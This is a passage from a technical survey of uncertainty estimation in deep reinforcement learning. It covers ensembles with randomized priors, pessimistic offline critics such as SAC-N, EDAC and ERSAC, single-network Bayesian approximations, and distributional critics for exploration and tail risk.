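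The proposed repair gives each member a second network $p_k$ with random weights that training never changes. The member's Q-function is the sum of this prior function and a trainable network $f_{\theta_k}$, and the sum has to fit the data:

$$L(\theta_k) = \sum_t \left( r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} (f_{\theta_k^-} + p_k)(s'_t, a') - (f_{\theta_k} + p_k)(s_t, a_t) \right)^2.$$

Suppose the target at a familiar state is 0, and the prior functions of two members give +3 and −2 there. Their trainable networks learn −3 and +2, so both members predict 0. At a distant state, the prior functions might give −1 and 4. The networks have not been trained to cancel those values, so the members disagree. When the agent happens to follow the member with the higher estimate, it heads for the distant state, and the data it collects there reduces the disagreement.

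For a linear model with Gaussian noise, fitting noisy targets on top of a random prior function gives an exact posterior draw, because the prior function replaces the random center used in RLSVI. Another option is to keep the random center and penalize a network's weights for moving away from their random starting values. Osband and colleagues compared both on DeepSea grids of up to $N = 60$ rows, with 20 ensemble members, five runs per setting and a limit of 500,000 episodes. Only the additive prior function scaled to the large grids, with a learning time that grew roughly as $N^3$. The weight penalty brought little or no benefit, perhaps because keeping a large network's weights near their starting values does little to keep its outputs near their initial values. An exploration bonus computed from the true visit counts also did much worse than the prior functions.

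In a second test, a cart had to swing a hanging pole upright, with a small penalty for every push and a reward only while the pole was balanced near the center. The ensemble with prior functions was the only agent that ever earned a positive total reward. Its success depended on the scale of the random networks. When the scale was too small, the agent soon learned to keep the cart still, and when it was too large, training took longer to override the random networks. The scale is in effect an assumption about how valuable unknown states might be, and Osband and colleagues chose it by grid search.

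### Shared and separate targets

As in RLSVI, training each critic on its own target propagates disagreement about later states back to earlier ones. This doesn't happen with a shared target, so any disagreement about the earlier states comes from the critics' starting weights, noise in training and how each network generalizes.

Shared targets are still common because they are more stable, and because an average or minimum over many critics is a safer regression target than any single critic's estimate. The choice depends partly on the ensemble's purpose. For exploration, disagreement about distant states must carry back to the value estimates at the state where the agent chooses an action. An agent designed to be cautious can instead lower the shared target.

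The two kinds of caution accumulate differently, however. When critics share a target that includes the subtraction, the agent subtracts a margin at every step of a path, and the total can far exceed the real uncertainty. With separate targets, independent errors within each critic partly cancel along the path, and the agent subtracts the final spread only once. O'Donoghue and colleagues found the same difference between adding standard deviations and adding variances for exploration bonuses.

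Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue in *Why So Pessimistic?* that shared pessimistic targets can also produce estimates that are in effect too optimistic. Their algorithm, MSG, trains entirely separate critics, each on its own targets. It applies pessimism only when the actor chooses actions, by maximizing the critics' mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. In their experiments on fixed datasets, training the critics independently was critical to performance.

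### Pessimistic ensembles for fixed datasets

The most widely used pessimistic ensemble, SAC-N, does share its target. It extends soft actor-critic, an actor-critic method with a bonus for keeping the actor's choices varied, from two critics to $N$. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, train every critic on the lowest of the $N$ estimates for the next state:

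$$y = r + \gamma \left( \min_{i} Q_i(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s') \right).$$

The last term is the bonus for variety. If the estimates behave like independent Gaussian draws, their expected minimum falls further below the mean as the number of critics, $N$, grows. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations for 2 critics, 1.5 for 10, 2.2 for 50 and 3.0 for 500. Adding critics therefore makes the minimum more cautious, but going from 10 to 500 takes far more computation and only doubles the gap.

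This helps explain why SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics on the datasets for a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Five or fewer were enough on datasets that mixed experience from different stages of an agent's training, which cover more of the possible actions.

EDAC, from the same paper, makes its critics disagree so that it needs fewer of them to be cautious. For each pair of critics, it measures the cosine similarity of their gradients with respect to the action and penalizes gradients that point the same way. When the gradients align, moving the action away from the data in some direction raises every critic's estimate, including the lowest. When they point in different directions, at least one estimate is likely to fall, which lowers the minimum. EDAC needed fewer than 50 critics on the hopping tasks and performed marginally better than SAC-N. However, the spread of its critics can no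 longer be clearly interpreted as a posterior, because the penalty deliberately creates part of the disagreement.

### An uncertainty set instead of a minimum

SAC-N takes the minimum over its critics' estimates separately for each action. Suppose two critics estimate the values of two actions as (10, 2) and (2, 10), and the policy picks each action half the time. Each critic's estimates average to 6 under this policy. SAC-N combines the lowest estimate for each action into (2, 2), so it estimates the policy's value as 2.

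Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the minimum with a set $\mathcal{U}(s)$ of plausible Q-vectors, each of which lists a value for every action. Their algorithm, Epistemic Robust Soft Actor-Critic (ERSAC), looks for the vector in the set that is worst for the current policy:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{q \in \mathcal{U}(s')} \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[ q(a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s') \right].$$

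If the set is a box that spans the range of estimates for each action, the method reduces to SAC-N. If it is the convex hull of the critics' vectors, the worst case is the single critic that gives the policy the lowest value, which in the example gives 6. The third option is an ellipsoid around the mean vector $\hat\mu$, with a shape that follows the covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the estimates and a radius $\Upsilon$ large enough to hold, for instance, 90 percent of the critics. The policy's worst-case value then has a closed form,

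$$\langle \pi, \hat\mu \rangle - \Upsilon \sqrt{\pi^\top \hat\Sigma\, \pi}.$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the policy's value across the critics, so using the ellipsoid subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty about the policy as a whole. The hull and the box give the same result for a policy that always takes the same action.

To test the method, Chenreddy and Delage generated datasets with policies that had different attitudes to risk. In one task, the agent decides when to replace a deteriorating machine. A cautious policy replaces it early, so its dataset contains little about old machines, and collecting more data from the same policy does not help much.

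The advantage over SAC-N was largest with little data. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 100 is a reference policy. On a spacecraft-landing task with 1,000 transitions, SAC-N scored 69, the hull 74 and the ellipsoid 97. With 100,000 transitions, they scored 98, 100 and 104. In RiverSwim, a small task in which the agent swims against a current, they scored 47, 58 and 60 with ten transitions per state, and all scored at least 96 with a hundred. On machine replacement with a hundred transitions per state, SAC-N scored slightly higher than the 90 percent ellipsoid, 97 to 95.

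These comparisons do not fully separate the effect of the set's shape from the effect of its pessimism. The box is always at least as pessimistic as the hull, and on the smallest datasets an ellipsoid around 90 percent of the critics did better than one around all of them. A SAC-N agent with fewer critics would also have been less pessimistic, which might have narrowed the performance gap.

### What an ensemble costs

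A full ensemble of $K$ networks takes $K$ times the memory and roughly $K$ times the computation of a single network, but represents only $K$ hypotheses. If an action has a 4 percent chance of being the best, there is about a two in three chance that no member of an ensemble of ten independent posterior draws ranks it highest.

Sharing experience among ensemble members can also hurt their performance. In Bootstrapped DQN with ten heads, each head chooses the actions in only about a tenth of the episodes, so most of its training data comes from the other heads. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found that this can make individual members considerably worse than a single agent trained alone. They attributed the drop to the small share of self-generated data and the difficulty of learning from other members' behavior. A larger replay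 buffer did not reliably help, and reducing the ensemble's size sacrificed some of its benefits. Diversity makes an ensemble useful for exploration, but it also makes the ensemble harder to train because each member's experience is less relevant to the others.

The cost in memory and computation is easier to reduce. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let all members share one weight matrix $W$ per layer. Member $k$ owns only two vectors, $v_k$ and $s_k$, which rescale the shared weights:

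$$W_k = W \circ (v_k s_k^\top),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten separate matrices contain 655,360 weights, while the shared version needs 70,656, only 8 percent more than a single network. The vectors start as random patterns of plus and minus ones, which makes the members differ from the outset. As in SAC-N, all of them train on the minimum.

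On 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for simulated robots, the rank-one network scored an average of 83.6 over four runs. PBRL, which uses separate networks with prior functions, averaged 74.4, and EDAC with ten critics averaged 71.2. The rank-one network took 17.8 seconds per training epoch, while PBRL took 103. Some of the rank-one network's advantage comes from other changes, such as updating the actor half as often and rewarding it for staying close to actions in the data. EDAC was also at a disadvantage on the hopping tasks, because the original EDAC experiments used more than ten critics there.

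The number of heads matters a great deal. For each number of heads, the table shows Nguyen and colleagues' result on one walking-robot dataset and how far below the mean the minimum of that many independent Gaussian estimates would be expected to fall.

| Heads | Expected margin (standard deviations) | Average return | Average Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 300 billion |
| 5 | 1.16 | 92.9 | 410 |
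| 10 | 1.54 | 112.8 | 373 |
| 15 | 1.74 | 23 | −5 million |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.4 | −2 trillion |

The margin rises gently, while the Q-values go from far too high to far too low. A slight excess of optimism or pessimism evidently feeds back through the targets and grows with every update. At 15 or 20 heads, the estimates are not useful as lower confidence bounds. Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of heads by random search, which is a problem for the method's intended use because an agent restricted to old records may have no safe way to find out which setting works. Another reason for doubt is that *Why So Pessimistic?* tested ensemble approximations from supervised learning that require less computation, and found that they did not match MSG with fully separate networks.

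### A Bayesian last layer

Some researchers dispense with the ensemble and look for uncertainty in one network. The simplest method treats everything up to the last hidden layer as a fixed description $\phi(s)$ of the state. The Q-value of each action is then a weighted sum of known features, $Q(s,a) = w_a^\top \phi(s)$, and the Gaussian regression formula from RLSVI applies to the weights $w_a$. If $\Sigma_a$ is their posterior covariance, the standard deviation of the Q-value is

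$$\sqrt{\phi(s)^\top \Sigma_a\, \phi(s)}.$$

Azizzadenesheli, Brunskill and Anandkumar built a Q-learning agent on this principle in 2018. The last hidden layer of DQN has 512 units, so each action needs one 512-by-512 matrix, which is manageable. The spread shrinks as the agent collects more data.

The calculation does not include uncertainty about the features. Early in training, a network may map an unexplored room and a familiar corridor to nearly the same $\phi$ because it has not yet learned to tell them apart. The formula then gives the room nearly the same low uncertainty as the corridor. The features also keep changing during training, so the agent has to recompute the covariance from old transitions. Treating Bellman targets as independent data also remains a problem.

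### Dropout and noisy layers

Dropout switches off random units at each training step to prevent overfitting. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on when the network makes predictions and treating the varying outputs as posterior samples. This requires almost no extra work, but the size of the variation depends on the dropout rate, which the user chooses in advance. Osband and colleagues prove that a network trained to the optimum on a dataset has the same dropout distribution as one trained to the optimum on a thousand copies of that dataset.

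They work out a small case in which $d$ units add up to an estimate of an average payout, and each unit stays on with probability $p$. If $\mu$ is the mean of the resulting estimates, their standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \mu \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{dp}}.$$

With dropout on 100 units at $p = 0.5$, the spread is a tenth of the mean. A slot machine that pays 0.6 on average gets a spread of about 0.06, whether the agent has played it ten times or ten million times. If a machine has lost on its only play, the mean and spread are both 0, so the agent treats it as certain to pay nothing. In a bandit with two slightly different machines, the total loss from this kind of sampling grows in proportion to time, because there is always some chance that dropout removes the better machine's units.

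Noisy layers let training set the amount of noise. In NoisyNet, which Fortunato and colleagues introduced in 2018, each weight is a learned mean plus random noise with a learned scale. The difficulty is the squared error. If the network's output $X$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the target $Y$ is independent of it with mean $\mu_Y$ and variance $\sigma_Y^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(X-Y)^2\right] = (\mu - \mu_Y)^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma_Y^2.$$

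The loss is lowest when $\mu = \mu_Y$ and $\sigma = 0$, however uncertain the target is. Training long enough on a few transitions can therefore remove the noise at those states, so the size of the noise depends on training time as well as the amount of data. Osband and colleagues admit that the lemma may amount to little more than "do not use the squared loss" for this purpose, and they suggest matching the whole distribution of the target as a possible remedy. In their experiments, neither dropout nor NoisyNet scaled to large DeepSea grids, even after tuning.

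### Epistemic neural networks

A network can also take a random index $z$ as an extra input and return a different Q-function for each value of $z$. An ensemble is a special case in which $z$ is the number of a member. Osband, Wen and colleagues developed the general form in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), along with an inexpensive design called the epinet. The version in ERSAC computes

$$Q(s,a,z) = \mu(s,a) + \sigma^L(\psi(s),a,z) + \sigma^P(\psi(s),a,z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

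Here $\mu$ is an ordinary Q-network and $\psi(s)$ is its last hidden layer. Training updates the small network $\sigma^L$ but not $\sigma^P$, which serves the same purpose as a randomized prior function. An agent can use the epinet for Thompson sampling by drawing one $z$ and keeping it for an episode.

The training target must vary with $z$, or the index would have no purpose. Each stored transition therefore gets a random vector $c$ of length 1, and the network trains on the target $y + \bar\sigma \langle c, z \rangle$. For a given $z$, every transition has its own fixed perturbation, just as each draw in RLSVI has its own fixed noise. If a state-action pair has occurred $n$ times, the perturbations partly average out and leave a spread of about $\bar\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which depends on the amount of data, unlike the spread from dropout.

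Chenreddy and Delage make both small networks linear in $z$, so the Q-values are Gaussian and the ellipsoid can be computed without sampling. On the landing task, this took 0.10 seconds per epoch, compared with 0.56 for an ensemble, and the scores were about the same. On fixed datasets from five Atari games, the epinet version beat SAC-N in every game, by 5 to 20 points. It also had the highest average in two games, Seaquest and Hero, but it beat the best established method by only 2 points, with three runs per game and standard deviations of about 5.

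ERSAC still uses one target for all values of $z$. Chenreddy and Delage note that, without further regularization, the best fit to this target is a single point. The random perturbations and the fixed prior network prevent that collapse, but only the lowered target carries uncertainty about the next state back to the previous one.

### Epistemic Value Estimation

Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023), in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*, put a Gaussian distribution over every weight in the network. They draw on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which holds that, under certain regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the best-fitting parameters as data accumulate:

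$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}\left(\hat\theta,\; \tfrac{1}{n}\, \mathcal{I}^{-1}\right), \qquad \mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log f_\theta\, \nabla_\theta \log f_\theta^\top\right].$$

The matrix $\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the likelihood of the data responds to a small change in the weights. The likelihood $f_\theta$ here describes the whole return, as a Gaussian with the Q-value as its mean. Since a full matrix for a large network would not fit in memory, the agent keeps only the diagonal, a running average $F_i$ of the squared gradient for each weight. It then draws

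$$\theta_i' = \hat\theta_i + \frac{z_i}{\sqrt{n\,\omega\,(F_i + \epsilon)}}, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

where $\omega$ sets the amount of exploration and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

A table of Q-values shows why this is reasonable. Suppose the noise has variance 1, and $n_i$ of the $n$ transitions concern entry $i$. The gradient for that entry is zero on all the other transitions, so the squared gradients give an $F_i$ of about $n_i/n$, which is proportional to the visit count. With $\omega = 1$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, the variance of the draw is $1/n_i$, the same as the variance of an average of $n_i$ observations.

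The agent acts greedily on one draw of the weights in each episode and also uses drawn weights to compute its Bellman targets. Schmitt and colleagues tested it on the 468 task variations of bsuite, a benchmark collection that includes DeepSea, with 30 runs of each. The agent matched Bootstrapped DQN with randomized priors, including on exploration, where ordinary DQN barely beat random play. The ensemble had 20 members, so the single network had one-twentieth as many parameters. On a DeepSea grid of size 30, the agent found the treasure in more than 70 percent of its 10,000 episodes. Both methods did slightly worse than DQN on tasks that test robustness to reward scale.

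The exploration score fell sharply when Schmitt and colleagues computed the targets with the best-fitting weights instead of the drawn ones. It also fell sharply with the common ReLU activation, whose output and gradient are zero for all negative inputs. The researchers suspect that the zero gradients interfere with the posterior estimate. The formula makes this plausible, since a weight with no gradient has $F_i = 0$ and only the tiny $\epsilon$ limits its noise. A "leaky" activation, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, solved the problem.

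The match with Bootstrapped DQN is good evidence that one network can explore as well as twenty on small problems, but weaker evidence that the Gaussian is close to the posterior. The diagonal approximation ignores every correlation between weights, and Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks in reinforcement learning do not meet all of the theorem's assumptions. The scaling is also questionable. If the returns have variance $v$, exact regression gives an average of $n_i$ returns a variance of $v/n_i$. The algorithm does not divide its gradients by $v$, so noisier returns increase $F_i$ and the variance becomes $1/(v\,n_i)$. The agent therefore becomes more certain as the returns get noisier. This fits the finding that exploration suffered when the assumed return variance was set too high, and it means that the width of the distribution depends partly on tuning.

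## Does a distributional critic measure epistemic uncertainty?

Epistemic Value Estimation treats returns as Gaussian, with a width that the user chooses. A distributional critic instead learns the whole shape of the return distribution from data. The width of that distribution mostly reflects how much returns vary from one attempt to the next, which more data does not reduce, so a single distributional critic does not provide a margin of error on the Q-value. Researchers have therefore combined distributional critics with ensembles to measure epistemic uncertainty.

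### The distributional Bellman equation

The return $Z^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent actually collects after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$. It is a random variable whose mean is the Q-value, and it satisfies

$$Z^\pi(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma Z^\pi(S',A').$$

The capital letters stand for the random reward, next state and next action, and $\overset{D}{=}$ means both sides have the same distribution. In the two-state example, suppose the agent continues from A and then presses "right", which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. The return is 0.9 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. An ordinary critic would learn only the mean, 0.54.

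As with Q-values, the agent can start from any guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Proving that this converges requires a distance between distributions. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average gap between their quantiles,

$$w_1(\mu,\nu) = \int_0^1 \left| F_\mu^{-1}(\tau) - F_\nu^{-1}(\tau) \right| d\tau,$$

where the quantile $F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the value that the return stays below with probability $\tau$. Adding the same reward to two distributions leaves the distance between them unchanged, and discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$. Averaging over next states cannot push it above the largest distance among those states. If $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ denotes one update and $\bar w_1$ the largest distance over all states and actions, then

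$$\bar w_1(\mathcal{T}^\pi Z_1, \mathcal{T}^\pi Z_2) \le \gamma\, \bar w_1(Z_1, Z_2).$$

For a fixed policy with $\gamma = 0.9$, ten updates shrink any initial error to at most 35 percent of its size. When the agent is also improving its policy, there may be no single distribution to converge to, because several optimal policies can have very different return distributions (Zanger, 2026, *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

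### Three ways to represent a distribution

A network cannot output an arbitrary distribution, so each method restricts the shape. C51, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in 2017, fixes 51 evenly spaced return values and learns a probability for each. When a target falls between two of these values, C51 splits its probability between them. If the values are 1 apart and the target is 1.3, 70 percent of the probability goes to 1 and 30 percent to 2. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between this projected target and the prediction. The user has to choose the range of returns in advance.

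QR-DQN fixes the probabilities and learns the values. It outputs $K$ equally weighted quantiles at the levels $\tau_k = (2k-1)/2K$ and trains them with an asymmetric loss. For the 0.9 quantile, a return 1 above the prediction gives a loss of 0.9, and a return 1 below it gives a loss of 0.1. The average loss is lowest when a tenth of the returns lie above the prediction.

The implicit quantile network, or IQN, takes the level $\tau$ as an input, so one network can output any quantile. Each update draws a level $\tau$ for the prediction and another, $\tau'$, for the target, and computes the error

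$$\delta = r + \gamma Z_{\theta^-}(s',a';\tau') - Z_\theta(s,a;\tau).$$

The usual training loss is the quantile Huber loss,

$$\rho^\tau_\kappa(\delta) = \left|\tau - \mathbb{1}\{\delta<0\}\right| L_\kappa(\delta), \qquad
L_\kappa(\delta) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 \delta^2 & \text{if } |\delta| \le \kappa, \\ \kappa\left(|\delta| - \tfrac12\kappa\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\delta<0\}$ is 1 when the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. The squared part makes the loss smooth around zero but distorts the quantiles. For a fair coin flip that gives a reward of 0 or 1, with $\kappa = 1$, the best prediction at every level $\tau$ is $\tau$. The fitted returns are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29 instead of the true 0.5. So even the aleatoric spread can depend on how $\kappa$ compares with the size of the rewards.

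### A familiar gamble and an action tried once

In the earlier example of two slot machines, the first paid 1 on half of its million plays, and the second paid 1 on its only play. We now assume that the second machine always pays 1, but the agent does not know this.

With an accurate fit, half of the critic's quantiles for the first machine are at 0 and half at 1, so the fitted returns have a standard deviation of 0.5. For the second machine, every training target is 1, so all the quantiles settle at 1 and the standard deviation is 0. The epistemic uncertainty is the other way round: about 0.0005 for the first machine's average payout and 0.24 for the second's. (If the agent knew that the second machine was deterministic, one play would settle the payout. In an MDP, though, a deterministic action can still lead to a state whose value is unknown.)

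Suppose the agent explores by adding two standard deviations of the return to each mean. The first machine scores $0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ and the second scores 1. The agent therefore plays the first machine forever and earns, on average, 0.5 less per round than it would on the second. More play does not correct the mistake, because the bonus does not shrink.

Hao and colleagues describe one remedy, decaying left-truncated variance (DLTV), which uses the variance of the quantiles as a bonus but shrinks the bonus's multiplier during training. In the slot-machine example, the agent would switch to the second machine once the multiplier fell below 1. But the multiplier depends on training time instead of how many times the agent has tried each action, so the bonus for an untried action shrinks too.

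The fitted spread doesn't measure only aleatoric uncertainty either. For an unfamiliar action, the network still outputs a distribution, and its width depends on how the network extrapolates. Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2023), in *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a DeepSea grid of size 50 without rewards, where any predicted spread comes from the network, not the environment. Each agent always took the action that maximized one statistic of the predicted distribution (the mean, the variance or a higher moment), with 30 runs per setting. Except when agents maximized the mean, how much they explored depended strongly on whether the critic was categorical, like C51, or quantile-based. The spread can therefore carry some information about novelty, but how much depends on the type of critic, which is chosen independently of the data.

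### Tail risk

A distributional critic is well suited to avoiding rare disasters. A common measure of this risk is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of outcomes. If $Z$ is a total cost, CVaR equals the average of its quantiles $F_Z^{-1}(\tau)$ over all levels $\tau$ from $1-\epsilon$ to 1.

Suppose 5 percent of trips end in a crash that costs 100, and the rest cost nothing. The mean cost is 5, the worst half of trips cost 10 on average, and the worst 5 percent cost 100. An implicit quantile critic can estimate CVaR by averaging its outputs at random quantile levels between $1-\epsilon$ and 1, as the cost critic in Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic does.

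Keswani and colleagues bound the error of this estimate. Let $e(\tau)$ be the difference between the true and the predicted quantile at level $\tau$, and let $\delta$ now stand for the root-mean-square of $e$ over all levels. Then

$$\left|\text{CVaR}_\epsilon(Z) - \text{CVaR}_\epsilon(\hat Z)\right| \le \frac{1}{\epsilon}\int_{1-\epsilon}^{1}|e(\tau)|\,d\tau \le \frac{1}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\epsilon}\left(\int_{1-\epsilon}^{1} e(\tau)^2 d\tau\right)^{1/2} \le \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}.$$

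The first inequality holds because positive and negative errors can cancel. The second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality on an interval of length $\epsilon$, and the third holds because the squared error in the tail cannot exceed the squared error over all levels.

For $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound is $1.41\,\delta$, and for $\epsilon = 0.05$ it is $4.47\,\delta$. If $\delta$ is 2 and the cost limit is 25, as in most of Keswani and colleagues' experiments, the estimate could be wrong by up to 2.8 in the first case and 8.9 in the second. Protecting against rarer events therefore requires a more accurate critic. In principle, an agent could guarantee that it stays within the limit by enforcing a stricter one, lower by $\delta/\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

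But $\delta$ cannot be computed without the true distribution, and anyone who had that would not need the critic. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge this and keep the original limit, arguing that the low training loss indicates a small $\delta$. However, the loss measures how well the critic fits its own targets. Suppose the agent in the crash example has made one trip, without a crash. A critic that predicts a cost of 0 at every level fits this trip perfectly. Yet $\delta$ is 22.4, and the estimated CVaR at $\epsilon = 0.05$ is wrong by 100, the largest error that the bound allows. This method controls tail risk only where the agent has enough data to estimate the tail.

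### Better value learning

Distributional critics also tend to learn better Q-values, even when the agent uses only the mean of the distribution. *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues, 2018) compiles scores on 55 Atari games, where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is human level. The median score was 79 percent for DQN, 178 percent for C51 and 193 percent for QR-DQN. All three explore with the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, so a better exploration rule does not explain the difference.

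Zanger writes that the reason is not yet well understood. The quantile Huber loss may make learning steadier because its gradient never exceeds $\kappa$, so one extreme target cannot change the weights much. This cannot be the whole explanation, since many versions of DQN also clip large errors. Langevin Soft Actor-Critic, an agent that samples critic weights, also uses a distributional critic.

### Information-directed exploration

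Nikolov and colleagues use an ensemble for epistemic uncertainty and a distributional critic for aleatoric uncertainty. A noisy action teaches the agent less per attempt, so it should need a better reason to try one. Let $\mu(a)$ and $\sigma(a)$ be the mean and standard deviation of an action's Q-value across the ensemble, and let $\rho(a)^2$ be the variance of its return, divided by the average variance over all actions. The agent computes a cautious estimate of the regret and an estimate of the information gained,

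$$\hat\Delta(a) = \max_{a'}\left[\mu(a') + \lambda\sigma(a')\right] - \left[\mu(a) - \lambda\sigma(a)\right], \qquad I(a) = \log\left(1 + \frac{\sigma(a)^2}{\rho(a)^2}\right),$$

and takes the action with the lowest $\hat\Delta(a)^2 / I(a)$. Small constants prevent division by zero.

Suppose two actions have means of 1.00 and 0.95, and both have an epistemic standard deviation of 0.5. The first is noisier, with $\rho^2 = 1.75$ compared with $0.25$ for the second. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the regret estimates are 0.10 and 0.15, and the information gains are 0.13 and 0.69. The agent minimizes the ratio of squared regret to information gain, which is 0.075 for the first action and 0.032 for the second, so it takes the second even though its mean is slightly lower. An optimistic agent would choose the first. Thompson sampling would choose the first 53 percent of the time, regardless of the noise.

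On Atari, the agent had ten Q-value heads, trained as in Bootstrapped DQN, and one C51 head. Nikolov and colleagues kept the C51 head's gradients out of the shared layers so that the agent could not benefit from distributional training of those layers. Over three runs per game, the agent's median score was 253 percent, compared with 218 percent for IQN, 187 percent for a version of the agent that treated all actions as equally noisy, and 139 percent for Bootstrapped DQN. Its mean score was almost the same as IQN's, at 1,058 percent compared with 1,048 percent.

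Comparing the two information-directed agents is a cleaner test of whether noise matters than comparing them with Bootstrapped DQN, which also used a different optimizer. Atari games contain little chance, but Nikolov and colleagues explain that the Bellman targets still vary because the policy that generates them keeps changing. Some of the "aleatoric" variance therefore comes from the learning process and may fall as the policy settles.

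A weakness of the method is that $\rho$ comes from a single critic, whose spread is unreliable for rarely tried actions, which are the actions where the information gain matters most. Nikolov and colleagues set a lower limit of 0.25 on $\rho^2$, mainly for numerical reasons, to stop the agent from fixating on actions that appeared to have no noise. Removing the limit changed scores on individual games only slightly.

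### Splitting the variance of an ensemble

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, obtain both uncertainties from a posterior over quantile critics. If $y_i(\theta)$ is quantile $i$ under the weights $\theta$, they define

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\text{var}_\theta\, y_i(\theta)\right], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \text{var}_i\left[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, y_i(\theta)\right].$$

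The epistemic part measures how much the critics disagree about each quantile. The aleatoric part is the spread across quantiles after averaging the critics. The two add up to the total variance over critics and quantiles.

Two draws from the posterior are enough for unbiased estimates of the epistemic and aleatoric variances. Half the mean squared difference between the two critics' quantiles estimates the epistemic variance, and the covariance of their quantiles estimates the aleatoric variance. Suppose one critic has quantiles (1, 9) and the other has (4, 6). The epistemic estimate is 4.5 and the aleatoric estimate is 4. The critics' own variances are 16 and 1, which average 8.5, the sum of the two estimates. Clements and colleagues prove that when the posterior is broad, a single critic's variance overstates the aleatoric variance on average, because it includes epistemic uncertainty.

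The definition also counts disagreement that doesn't affect the Q-value. In the example, both critics have a mean of 5, so they agree on the Q-value, and the 4.5 measures their disagreement about the *shape* of the distribution. An agent that only maximizes average reward has little use for that information. The same problem affects the proof that the estimates become precise as the number of quantiles grows, because the proof assumes that the critics' errors in different quantiles are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated errors would nearly cancel in the Q-value. With 50 quantiles, the variance of the Q-value would be only a fiftieth of the reported epistemic variance.

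Clements and colleagues tested an agent that subtracts a multiple of the aleatoric standard deviation from each action's mean and then explores by Thompson sampling with the epistemic variance. In a small grid world, a path along a cliff edge had an expected return of 4.8, but wind could blow the agent off. A safe path always returned 4. Over 30 runs, QR-DQN fell most often because it preferred the edge and also took random actions. Two cautious agents learned to take the safe path, but the one that used a single critic's variance overestimated the aleatoric uncertainty, took longer to find the path, and fell more often than the one that used the covariance.

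On MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, an agent without the risk penalty outperformed DQN, QR-DQN and Bootstrapped DQN over ten runs of 5 million steps. At the end of training, it still chose an action other than the apparent best in 10 to 20 percent of steps. Since QR-DQN performs worse when it takes more random actions, this suggests the agent chose sensibly when to explore.

However, both sampled critics train on the same targets, so they measure uncertainty about one update rather than the whole future, as Clements and colleagues acknowledge. Later methods use larger ensembles. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) combines implicit quantiles with a bootstrapped ensemble for a self-driving car. The aleatoric estimate helps the car balance risk against speed at intersections where its view is blocked, and the epistemic estimate identifies situations absent from training. *On the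 Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) directs exploration with the epistemic part, using value heads that differ in their starting weights and minibatches. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses the decomposition to choose which stored transitions to train on.

### Critics with different projections

Zanger and colleagues make an ensemble more diverse by mixing categorical and quantile critics. The two types extrapolate differently, so they tend to disagree in unfamiliar states even when the ensemble is small. All the critics learn from a shared target, the equal mixture of their predicted distributions.

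The agent measures disagreement by the average 1-Wasserstein distance between critics. This distance is useful because the error in a Q-value can never exceed the 1-Wasserstein distance between the estimated and the true return distribution. But with shared targets, disagreement reflects only the error of one update. The agent therefore learns a separate bonus,

$$b(s,a) = w_{\text{avg}}(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[b(s',a')\right],$$

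where $w_{\text{avg}}$ is the local disagreement, and takes the action with the highest mean plus a multiple of $b$. This is close in form to the uncertainty Bellman equation of O'Donoghue and colleagues, but it adds distances instead of variances, so it can overstate the uncertainty of a long chain.

The resulting agent, PE-DQN, used four distributional critics on the bsuite benchmark, while the ensembles it was compared with had 20 Q-networks. It did best on the exploration tasks. On DeepSea grids up to size 100, with 10,000 episodes and ten runs, its median number of episodes without a reward was roughly half that of the other methods. It was also the only agent that found the goal in all ten runs of all three versions of a first-person maze.

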